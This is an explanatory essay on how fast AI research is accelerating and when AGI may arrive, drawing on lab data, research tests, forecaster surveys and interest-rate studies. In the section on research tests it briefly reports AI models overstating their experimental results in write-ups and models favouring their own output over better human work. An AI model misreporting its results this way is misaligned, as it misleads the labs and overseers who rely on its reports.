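Economists have a standard formula for work that needs two inputs. Applied to AI research, with equal weight on each input, it is:

Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 – 1/σ

Y is research output, L is research labour (by people or AI), and C is the compute available for experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits how much the other can add to output. More of one input can make up for a lack of the other if σ is above 1.

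Suppose that all three quantities start at 1, and that AI then multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays fixed:

| Elasticity σ | Calculation | Research output | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 / (½ × 0.01 + ½) | about 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | √100 | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | (½ × 10 + ½)² | about 30 times | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour already gets the lab 99% of everything that labour could ever give it.

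In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity. They collected data on staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the mix changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. Their basic version gave an elasticity of about 2.6. They then assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so a lab with ten times the compute can't run ten times as many. This version gave an elasticity of around zero, at which extra labour adds nothing.

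The result therefore depends more on an assumption about experiments than on the data, which are limited. They cover only four companies, labs seldom publish what they spend on experiments, and nearly all the labour was human. Staff and compute mostly grew together, so nobody has observed a lab with 100 times the labour and the same chips.

There are reasons to doubt the very low estimates. An elasticity of 0.5 implies that a lab with unlimited flawless researchers would progress only twice as fast. Such researchers would catch bugs before wasting a training run, and could design smaller experiments to answer the same questions. Better methods also reduce the compute that a given experiment needs. However, these gains may be largest at first. Ten times more labour might remove most of the waste, leaving less for the next tenfold increase to remove. The formula can't represent this because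 it holds the elasticity constant.

### Two tests of research ability

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

Both models also overstated their results when they wrote them up, so they failed at interpreting results as well as at having ideas. A lab that relied on such reports would waste compute following up false discoveries. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method. The test covered only one method, and a different problem might have suited the models better.

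*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a more open-ended task. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, so they could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, $3,000 of AI use, and separate credit for renting GPUs. The original researchers then graded its papers as they would conference submissions.

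They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the first, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". The second paper tested a few signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work.

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one bug in the agents' software but did none of the research engineering. Before the experiment, nine of eleven expert collaborators had underestimated the agents' engineering ability, expecting them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

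The agents' main weakness was giving up on good ideas too early. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. In the first project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

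A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if a model is better at judging research than at producing it, it could serve as the grader for reinforcement learning. But they can't tell whether this reviewer is good enough, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

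Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written both, and they might have favoured their own approach to the question. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways, so a fault in the first setup is less likely to have caused the failures.

It is harder to say how much these failures would hold back a frontier lab. Agents already beat experts at some research tasks with a clear score, such as making a small language model train faster. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development consists of such tasks and how much needs open-ended research. If a lab can turn most of its work into measurable targets, agents could speed up that work a great deal even if they still can't write a decent paper.

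### The labs' own figures

OpenAI's measurements come from real work. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed unaided doubled between March and October 2026, to 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

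AI does most of the rating. In the September edition of these measurements, OpenAI explained that an AI agent judges whether each task succeeded, and that a task's length is an estimate of how long a person would have needed. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out is sensible for bug fixes, where the program either runs or doesn't, but open-ended research often ends without a clear success or failure, so the measure probably covers it least.

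OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

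Researchers' use of agents has grown even faster than the agents' success rates. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work. By November the median was $2,400 a day, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports up to $23,000 for the heaviest users. Such heavy use suggests that the agents help, but it is weak evidence of how much, because OpenAI's researchers don't pay these prices themselves.

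Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from below 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings used for the estimate.

A model that rates its maker's models may be biased, especially since Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work. The trend may be more reliable than the level, because a constant bias can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. The 26% doesn't mean that research went 26% faster, because Claude may lead the tasks that were easiest to hand over while people remain the limit on everything else. According to The Decoder, human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic by June.

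Asking the staff is the simplest method and perhaps the worst. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median answer was that the model Mythos Preview multiplied their output by about four. METR (2026) had serious objections to an earlier Anthropic survey, including its small sample and the framing of its questions. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In METR's trial, AI slowed the developers down, but they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

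### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, until the end of October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

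Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. According to Globaia, the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. This fits the research tests well, since an agent that can't choose a good question can still save months of work for a researcher who has chosen one.

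Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster the researchers themselves must be. Cotra works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps:

- Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs. For overall progress to double, methods must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast.
- Finding better methods takes labour and compute. With an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, labour must rise by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
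- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

Staff at Anthropic informally report a twelvefold gain, but this is another self-report, so it supports the calculation less than it seems to. Other estimates of the labour speed-up needed to double overall progress differ a lot. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about 5 times and suggests that the AI Futures Project's model would imply about 8. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take around ten times the uplift it then observed, or a speed-up of roughly 40 times. If Anthropic were right, the tenfold gain that Cotra infers could not have doubled its pace.

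Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that once AI lets researchers test more ideas, a lab has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them. In one published formula, progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, compute for experiments accounts for 45% of the gain, and Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because training a final model and testing ideas are different uses of chips.

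If AI was the reason for buying the chips, it is fair to credit AI with the past year's faster research. But forecasts also have to account for the chips themselves, because if faster research needs matching amounts of compute, it can't grow faster than the chip supply for long.

Cotra's article suggests that naively extrapolating the acceleration, with compounding, implies superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that time. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the argument that the forecast depends on most. Even so, the finding surprised well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Tadepalli uses, had expected a speed-up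 of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How long can compute keep growing?

Experiments already use most of a lab's research compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Only a small part of that $5 billion went to the final training runs of the models OpenAI released.

An episode at OpenAI in August 2026 suggests that researchers had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. The company restricted where people could run its Astra model because it might have had critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of GPUs doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but work on other models used about 85% of the freed capacity. Some of this may have been low-value work that people ran because idle chips are expensive, but if chips had been plentiful, more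 of them would probably have stood idle.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) is the best-known estimate of how far compute can grow. It concluded that a lab could probably carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. That would allow training compute to keep growing roughly fourfold a year until the end of the decade. Four things limit growth after that and may slow it sooner.

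In August 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, projected that the largest training run of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of electricity. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt. A lab can spread a run over several sites, but it then needs very fast connections between them.

Only a few companies can make the most advanced processors, the memory that sits beside them, and the packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI expected packaging and memory to limit supply more than processor production would. Running AI for customers also uses chips that could otherwise help develop new models.

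**Capital.** Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, a single run would cost about $1.1 trillion by 2035. No company could pay for that unless income from AI grew nearly as fast, so the trend probably can't last past the early 2030s unless AI has a very large effect on the economy.

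**Time.** A lab could also use more compute by training for longer, but a run that starts later can use better methods and chips. If better methods make compute 2.8 times as effective each year, as in the earlier estimate, the best length for a run with a fixed end date is 1 / ln(2.8) years, or about one year. Improvements in chips make it shorter. Once runs approach that length, labs can't keep increasing compute by training for longer.

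Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, considers chip and energy shortages. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thought a stall was unlikely because progress showed no sign of flattening. This is weak reassurance about the 2030s, because growth that will hit a limit may not flatten until it gets close.

If training compute stopped growing but methods kept improving at the old rate, the same amount of compute would become 2.8 times as effective each year, compared with a more than tenfold yearly gain from compute growth and better methods together. Methods would probably improve more slowly than that, because finding better ones also takes compute. AGI is therefore more likely to arrive in any given year before about 2030 than in any given year soon after, unless automated research makes up for the slowdown.

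### Erdil and Besiroglu's case for slower progress

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made the best-known argument of this kind on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025. Both had worked at Epoch AI before founding the company Mechanize. Erdil expected AI that could do any remote worker's job around 2045. Both believed that such AI would eventually transform the economy.

They argued that the large advances of the previous decade had come with enormous increases in compute, and that the world could supply only a few more tenfold increases before growth slowed. They said AI still lacked several abilities that ordinary jobs need, such as pursuing a goal coherently for weeks, and that each might require another large increase in compute. They also thought that research effort alone would not produce runaway progress, and compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution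 a "horsepower explosion". The Industrial Revolution also depended on new transport, finance, law and ways of organising work, which building more engines would not have produced.

Over the past year, Erdil's dates have held up less well than his reasoning. Agents have become much better at long tasks with far less than a thousandfold increase in compute, which suggests that the missing abilities were closer than he thought. But the compute limits remain, and the best evidence of faster research comes from a company whose supply of chips was growing at the same time. Erdil gave his view before the two research tests and the labs' 2026 measurements, so it may have changed since.

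In a March 2025 essay, Erdil and Matthew Barnett added that a researcher's job uses so many different abilities that AI would automate much other work before it could do all of it. Their claim seems doubtful for the coding in AI research, which agents have taken over sooner than most office work. It seems more plausible for the parts of AI research that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

### Experiments outside the computer

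AI research is unusually easy to speed up because its experiments run on computers. Drug development is slower because it requires trials in people. A company usually tests a promising drug for safety in a few dozen people, then for signs of benefit in a few hundred patients, then against existing treatment in hundreds or thousands more. This typically takes six years or longer, and only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved.

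More intelligence can't remove most of this wait, because the necessary information doesn't exist yet. Nobody understands the body well enough to calculate what a new molecule will do in an elderly patient who takes three other medicines. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks has to last until enough people in the comparison group have had one.

Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, used AI to find a biological target for a fatal lung disease and to design a molecule, rentosertib, that acts on it. It had a candidate drug in about 18 months, but then took more than four years to publish results from a twelve-week trial with 71 patients. The results, published in June 2025, were encouraging, but the trial was too small to establish that the drug worked, so larger trials were still needed.

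AI could still help by choosing better drug candidates. If three in ten drugs succeeded in trials instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many treatments, although each would take as long as before. Dario Amodei went further in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, arguing that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, partly because a few inventions, such as gene editing, make thousands of later experiments easier. He predicted about a tenfold acceleration rather than a thousandfold one because he accepted that cells and clinical trials would still limit the pace.

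AI itself faces the same kind of delay because it depends on hardware. A new chip factory takes several years to build and bring into full production, and a large power plant can take longer. An AI that found a better training method could put it to use within weeks, but one that designed a better chip factory would have to wait for people to build it.

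## What do researchers, forecasters and markets expect?

People who have seen the same evidence on compute, learning and automated research give dates for AGI ranging from 2028 to the next century. Some disagree about how fast AI will improve. Others are predicting different events, or answered before the release of systems that changed many people's views.

### Surveys of researchers

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. It asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told respondents to ignore how long adoption might take and to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) combines 1,714 answers into a forecast of a 10%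 chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060.

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every job, and the 50% date was 2116. A job consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could do every job too. The date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before giving a date for all jobs, respondents gave dates for a few particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated, which probably made them think about the hardest cases.

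Comparisons between years are more reliable, because AI Impacts kept the same wording. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier. The 2047 date, however, is based on opinions that are now three years old.

Forecasts also depend on who is asked. The forecasters whom Epoch AI scored on their predictions for 2025 had answered nearly the same question. Their 50% date was 2030, and Epoch AI reports that 90% of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040. They had volunteered for a forecasting exercise, and many belonged to a community that already worried about AGI arriving soon. The difference in wording may also have affected their answers, since the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) describes the question they were asked as covering only cognitive tasks.

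Sceptics often cite the March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI. But the 475 respondents were judging a method, so their answers don't show when they expected AGI. Someone who expected a new method to produce it in 2029 could have given the same answer as someone who expected no AGI this century. It is also unclear whether the reinforcement learning and long-running agents of 2026 count as scaled-up versions of what respondents knew in early 2025.

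### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since the summer of 2025. The panel includes computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute also surveys about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

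LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as employing a person. The institute asked how likely it was that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and, if they did, in which year. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

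These years assume that AGI arrives this century, so the experts' overall probability of AGI by 2050 is below 50%. Multiplying the two medians (0.8 × 0.5) puts it at about 40%. The same method gives about 20% by 2039 and 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The institute has had trouble with this kind of question before. In 2025 it reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. Critics pointed out in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) that the question had asked what share of panellists would later choose that scenario as the best match. An answer of 23% could mean certainty that 23% of the panel would choose it, or a 23% chance that everyone would. The institute corrected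 its report.

Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel raised its forecasts of AI's impact by 2040. The institute asked for these on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had badly underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament, raised theirs about twice as much.

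Superforecasters now also expect faster progress than experts on METR's tests. Their median forecast for when a model will succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Both groups expected the best 80% time horizon to be about three and a half hours at the end of 2026. METR had already measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model by 8 May, before the survey closed, so these forecasts implied little further progress that year. Since both groups put AGI about two decades after the eight-hour milestone, they evidently think most professional work is much harder to automate than METR's tasks.

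### Metaculus and prediction markets

Forecasters on Metaculus give an earlier date, but for a different event. Their main AGI question requires a single system to pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person, and to score well on several tests of knowledge. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. In February 2026 about 2,000 forecasters gave this a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. On 4 September a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog reported a median of February 2033. The date had barely moved in seven months, perhaps partly because some users had not updated their old forecasts.

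The model car requirement could delay a "yes" on the Metaculus question even if software could already do most office work. But a system could pass every part of the test and still be worse than a good lawyer at practising law, so the Metaculus standard is higher than LEAP's in some ways and lower in others.

Another Metaculus question asks whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) notes that the forecast has consistently exceeded 95% since autumn 2023. The LEAP experts' answers imply a probability of about 20% by 2039. A difference that large suggests the two groups are forecasting different events.

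On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people bet money on outcomes. A typical contract pays one dollar if an event happens by a certain date, so its price roughly equals the probability traders give the event. This works less well for distant events. Suppose everyone agrees that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2033. If safe bonds pay 5% a year, an expected 50 cents in seven years is worth about 36 cents now, so traders will appear to see a 36% chance unless the exchange pays interest.

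The exchange also needs a rule for deciding who has won, and some contracts have depended on whether OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI. This was a problem at the Astra launch, when OpenAI did not officially adopt Greg Brockman's view that AGI had arrived. Traders in such contracts are betting on what the company will announce as well as on what its models can do.

### How the authors of AI 2027 changed their forecasts

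In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research, leading to superintelligence by the end of 2027. They chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year, which can be earlier than the median, the date by which they saw a 50% chance. For example, if AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 15% chance in each of the next few years, 2027 is the most likely year but the median is 2029.

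Confusion about these dates produced misleading headlines in January 2026. The Inc. article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo now expected superintelligence in 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that its website displayed by default a forecast from its new model using the settings of Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author. Several newspapers treated that forecast as Kokotajlo's view. His own median forecast for AGI that month was December 2030.

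The project defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table shows both men's medians. The April 2026 dates are calculated from the project's reported shift of about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
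| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo pushed his forecast date back by more than two years in the nine months after AI 2027 appeared. One reason was the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. The new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

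The forecasts then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The change came partly from faster growth in METR's time horizons and partly from judgement. Kokotajlo had thought that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That shortens his forecast by about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his assumed rate of one doubling every four months. No experiment has established which requirement is right.

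In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a method based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

months until automated coder = d × log₂((U* – 1) / (U – 1))

U is today's uplift, U* is the uplift at which AI could replace the engineers, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated U at 2, U* at 20 and d at 5, which gives 21 months, or about May 2028. If AI makes engineers 1.04 times as fast today, which he considered roughly a lower bound, the date becomes spring 2030. If it makes them four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported, the date becomes September 2027. Uncertainty about today's uplift alone can therefore move the forecast by two and a half years.

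Methods based on time horizons and on the leading AI company's revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is limited support because the same forecasters chose the numbers for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Revenue is also a doubtful guide to ability, since a company can sell more AI without making it much more capable.

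The AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. It said its dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it down. Kokotajlo's August forecast on the project's website had a median of November 2028 for AGI. Anyone who expects regulation to delay AI would expect a later date. The project had not published a newer forecast by 24 November.

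In 2026, other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher raised their probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

### Why AGI might raise interest rates

Investors lose money when they misjudge the future, so economists have looked for expectations about AGI in interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Lenders can then charge more. In the standard model, this gives:

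r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1% and γ equal to 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. If γ is 2, the same increase in growth raises the rate by 16 percentage points instead of 8.

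In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that fear of AGI should also raise real interest rates, because people who think AI may kill them have less reason to save for old age. They developed the argument later that year in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. Since 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low at the time, they concluded that either AGI was far away or investors were badly underestimating it.

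*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used the argument more aggressively. It reported one-year and 30-year real rates of 1.2% and 1.6% in May 2023, and called the one-year rate "utterly at odds" with AGI within 20 years. The 30-year rate is much better evidence, because in this model a one-year rate depends on expected growth over the next year, and someone who expects AGI in 2040 need not expect unusual growth in 2024.

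Real rates have risen a good deal since then. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was 2.91% after inflation on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Suppose that real rates would be 3% without AGI, and that AGI in five years would raise them to 11%. The average over ten years would be about 7% if AGI were certain to arrive then, and about 4% if it had a 25% chance. On these assumptions, the current yield implies that investors see almost no chance of an AGI boom that soon. But if rates without AGI would be only 1.5%, the same yield implies a chance of about 30%. Nobody can observe what rates would be without AGI, so the yield can't show how likely investors think an early AGI boom is.

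Investors also disagree about why rates have risen. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the increase in ten-year US rates since February came from real rates, so expected inflation is not the main cause. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank thinks investors may be expecting a productivity boom from AI (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links higher rates to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. Borrowing to build data centres can push up interest rates even if no buyer of the bonds expects AGI.

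Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits for pushing up long-term yields. When AI shares fell sharply in early November, these yields hardly changed, although they should have fallen if AI had been pushing them up. This is useful evidence against the explanation based on AI-related borrowing, but it covers only one week. The sell-off was also about data-centre permits and regulation, which may not have changed anyone's view of what AI will eventually do.

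### What happens to bonds when a new model appears?

Andrews and Farboodi avoided some of these problems by looking at short periods around 30 AI model releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Standard economic theory predicts that bond yields should rise when an impressive model appears, if good news about AI raises expected growth. Yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

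To check whether this could be chance, they repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. If releases had no effect, a result this extreme would occur about 4% of the time in the period from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after. Over 30 trading days on each side, the chance was 13%, so the evidence for a lasting decline is weaker.

They also split the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters moved their AGI date earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that moved the date earlier, where the corresponding figures were 0.7% and 4%. There was no clear rise in yields around the other 13. This pattern makes it more likely that investors were responding to AI, though Andrews and Farboodi could not rule out every other explanation.

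If the standard model is right and γ is 2, each release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or almost 1.5 points over 30 releases. Investors are unlikely to have become so much gloomier about growth while AI was improving so quickly. A fall in the perceived risk of extinction could also explain lower yields, but the fall would have to be similarly large.

People who hold government bonds may expect to miss out on the growth from AGI. An abstract by the economist Caleb Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes a model in which AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% but lowers safe interest rates to near zero. In this model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while others may earn less from their work and want safe savings. Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*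 (2025) reached the opposite result, with the prospect of AGI raising one-year rates to between 10% and 16%. In that model, wealthier households would control more AI labour once AGI arrived. Different assumptions about who benefits from AI can therefore reverse its effect on interest rates.

AI could also make government debt safer. Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would raise US tax revenue much more than government spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would make US debt worth $1.3 trillion more. But Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against a US default changed little around model releases, which counts against this explanation. Kung and Paron also acknowledge that Congress might use the extra revenue for tax cuts.

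Daniel Björkegren's follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), compared closed models, which companies keep to themselves, with open models, whose weights anyone can download. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it found that yields fell after closed releases but rose after open ones. This would make sense if investors care about who gets the gains from AI as well as how large they are.

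The bond studies suggest that investors think AI could affect the whole economy, but they don't show when AGI will arrive. Low or flat rates wouldn't show that AGI is far away either, because investors could be wrong, or AI could be pushing rates up and down at the same time. Even an investor who is sure that rates will eventually rise may lose money for years before they do.

### Why high share prices don't settle it

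Investors can pay high prices for AI shares without expecting AGI. To be worth $1 trillion at 25 times annual profit, a company needs to earn $40 billion a year. Several technology companies already earn more than that from phones, advertising and ordinary software, so a very successful AI business could too, with products well short of AGI.

Some investors may also buy AI shares as insurance in case AI takes away their income. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model of this. AI agents wrote the paper apart from its preface, but the argument is easy to check. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and a share will pay $10 if it does and $1 if it doesn't. The average payment is $1.90. If investors value a dollar three times as much in the world where AI has taken their jobs, they will pay up to $3.90. Someone who ignored the insurance value would infer from that price that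 AGI had a 32% chance.

AGI could also hurt today's AI companies. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* notes that competitors might overtake them or governments might seize their profits. A low share price would therefore be poor evidence against AGI. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the S&P 500 index of large US companies or in Nvidia's shares around the model releases, even though Nvidia sells chips to several of the labs.

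### Comparing the forecasts

The table gives the date by which each group or person saw a 50% chance of AGI. The LEAP dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

| Who | When they answered | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
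| Volunteer forecasters (Epoch AI) | Around the start of 2025 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2030 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as the LEAP experts | 2047 |
| Eli Lifland | April 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About mid-2033 |
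| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Same as Lifland, with no deliberate slowdown | November 2028 |
| Metaculus forecasters | September 2026 | One system passes tests of conversation, knowledge and robotics | February 2033 |

Definitions explain some of the differences, but not the largest disagreement among the recent forecasts. Kokotajlo sets a higher standard for ability than LEAP, requiring AI to match top experts, yet his date is about two decades earlier. He expects automated coding to speed up AI research enough to close the remaining gaps within a year or so. If the LEAP experts expected the same, their AGI date would probably be much closer to their date for eight-hour software tasks.

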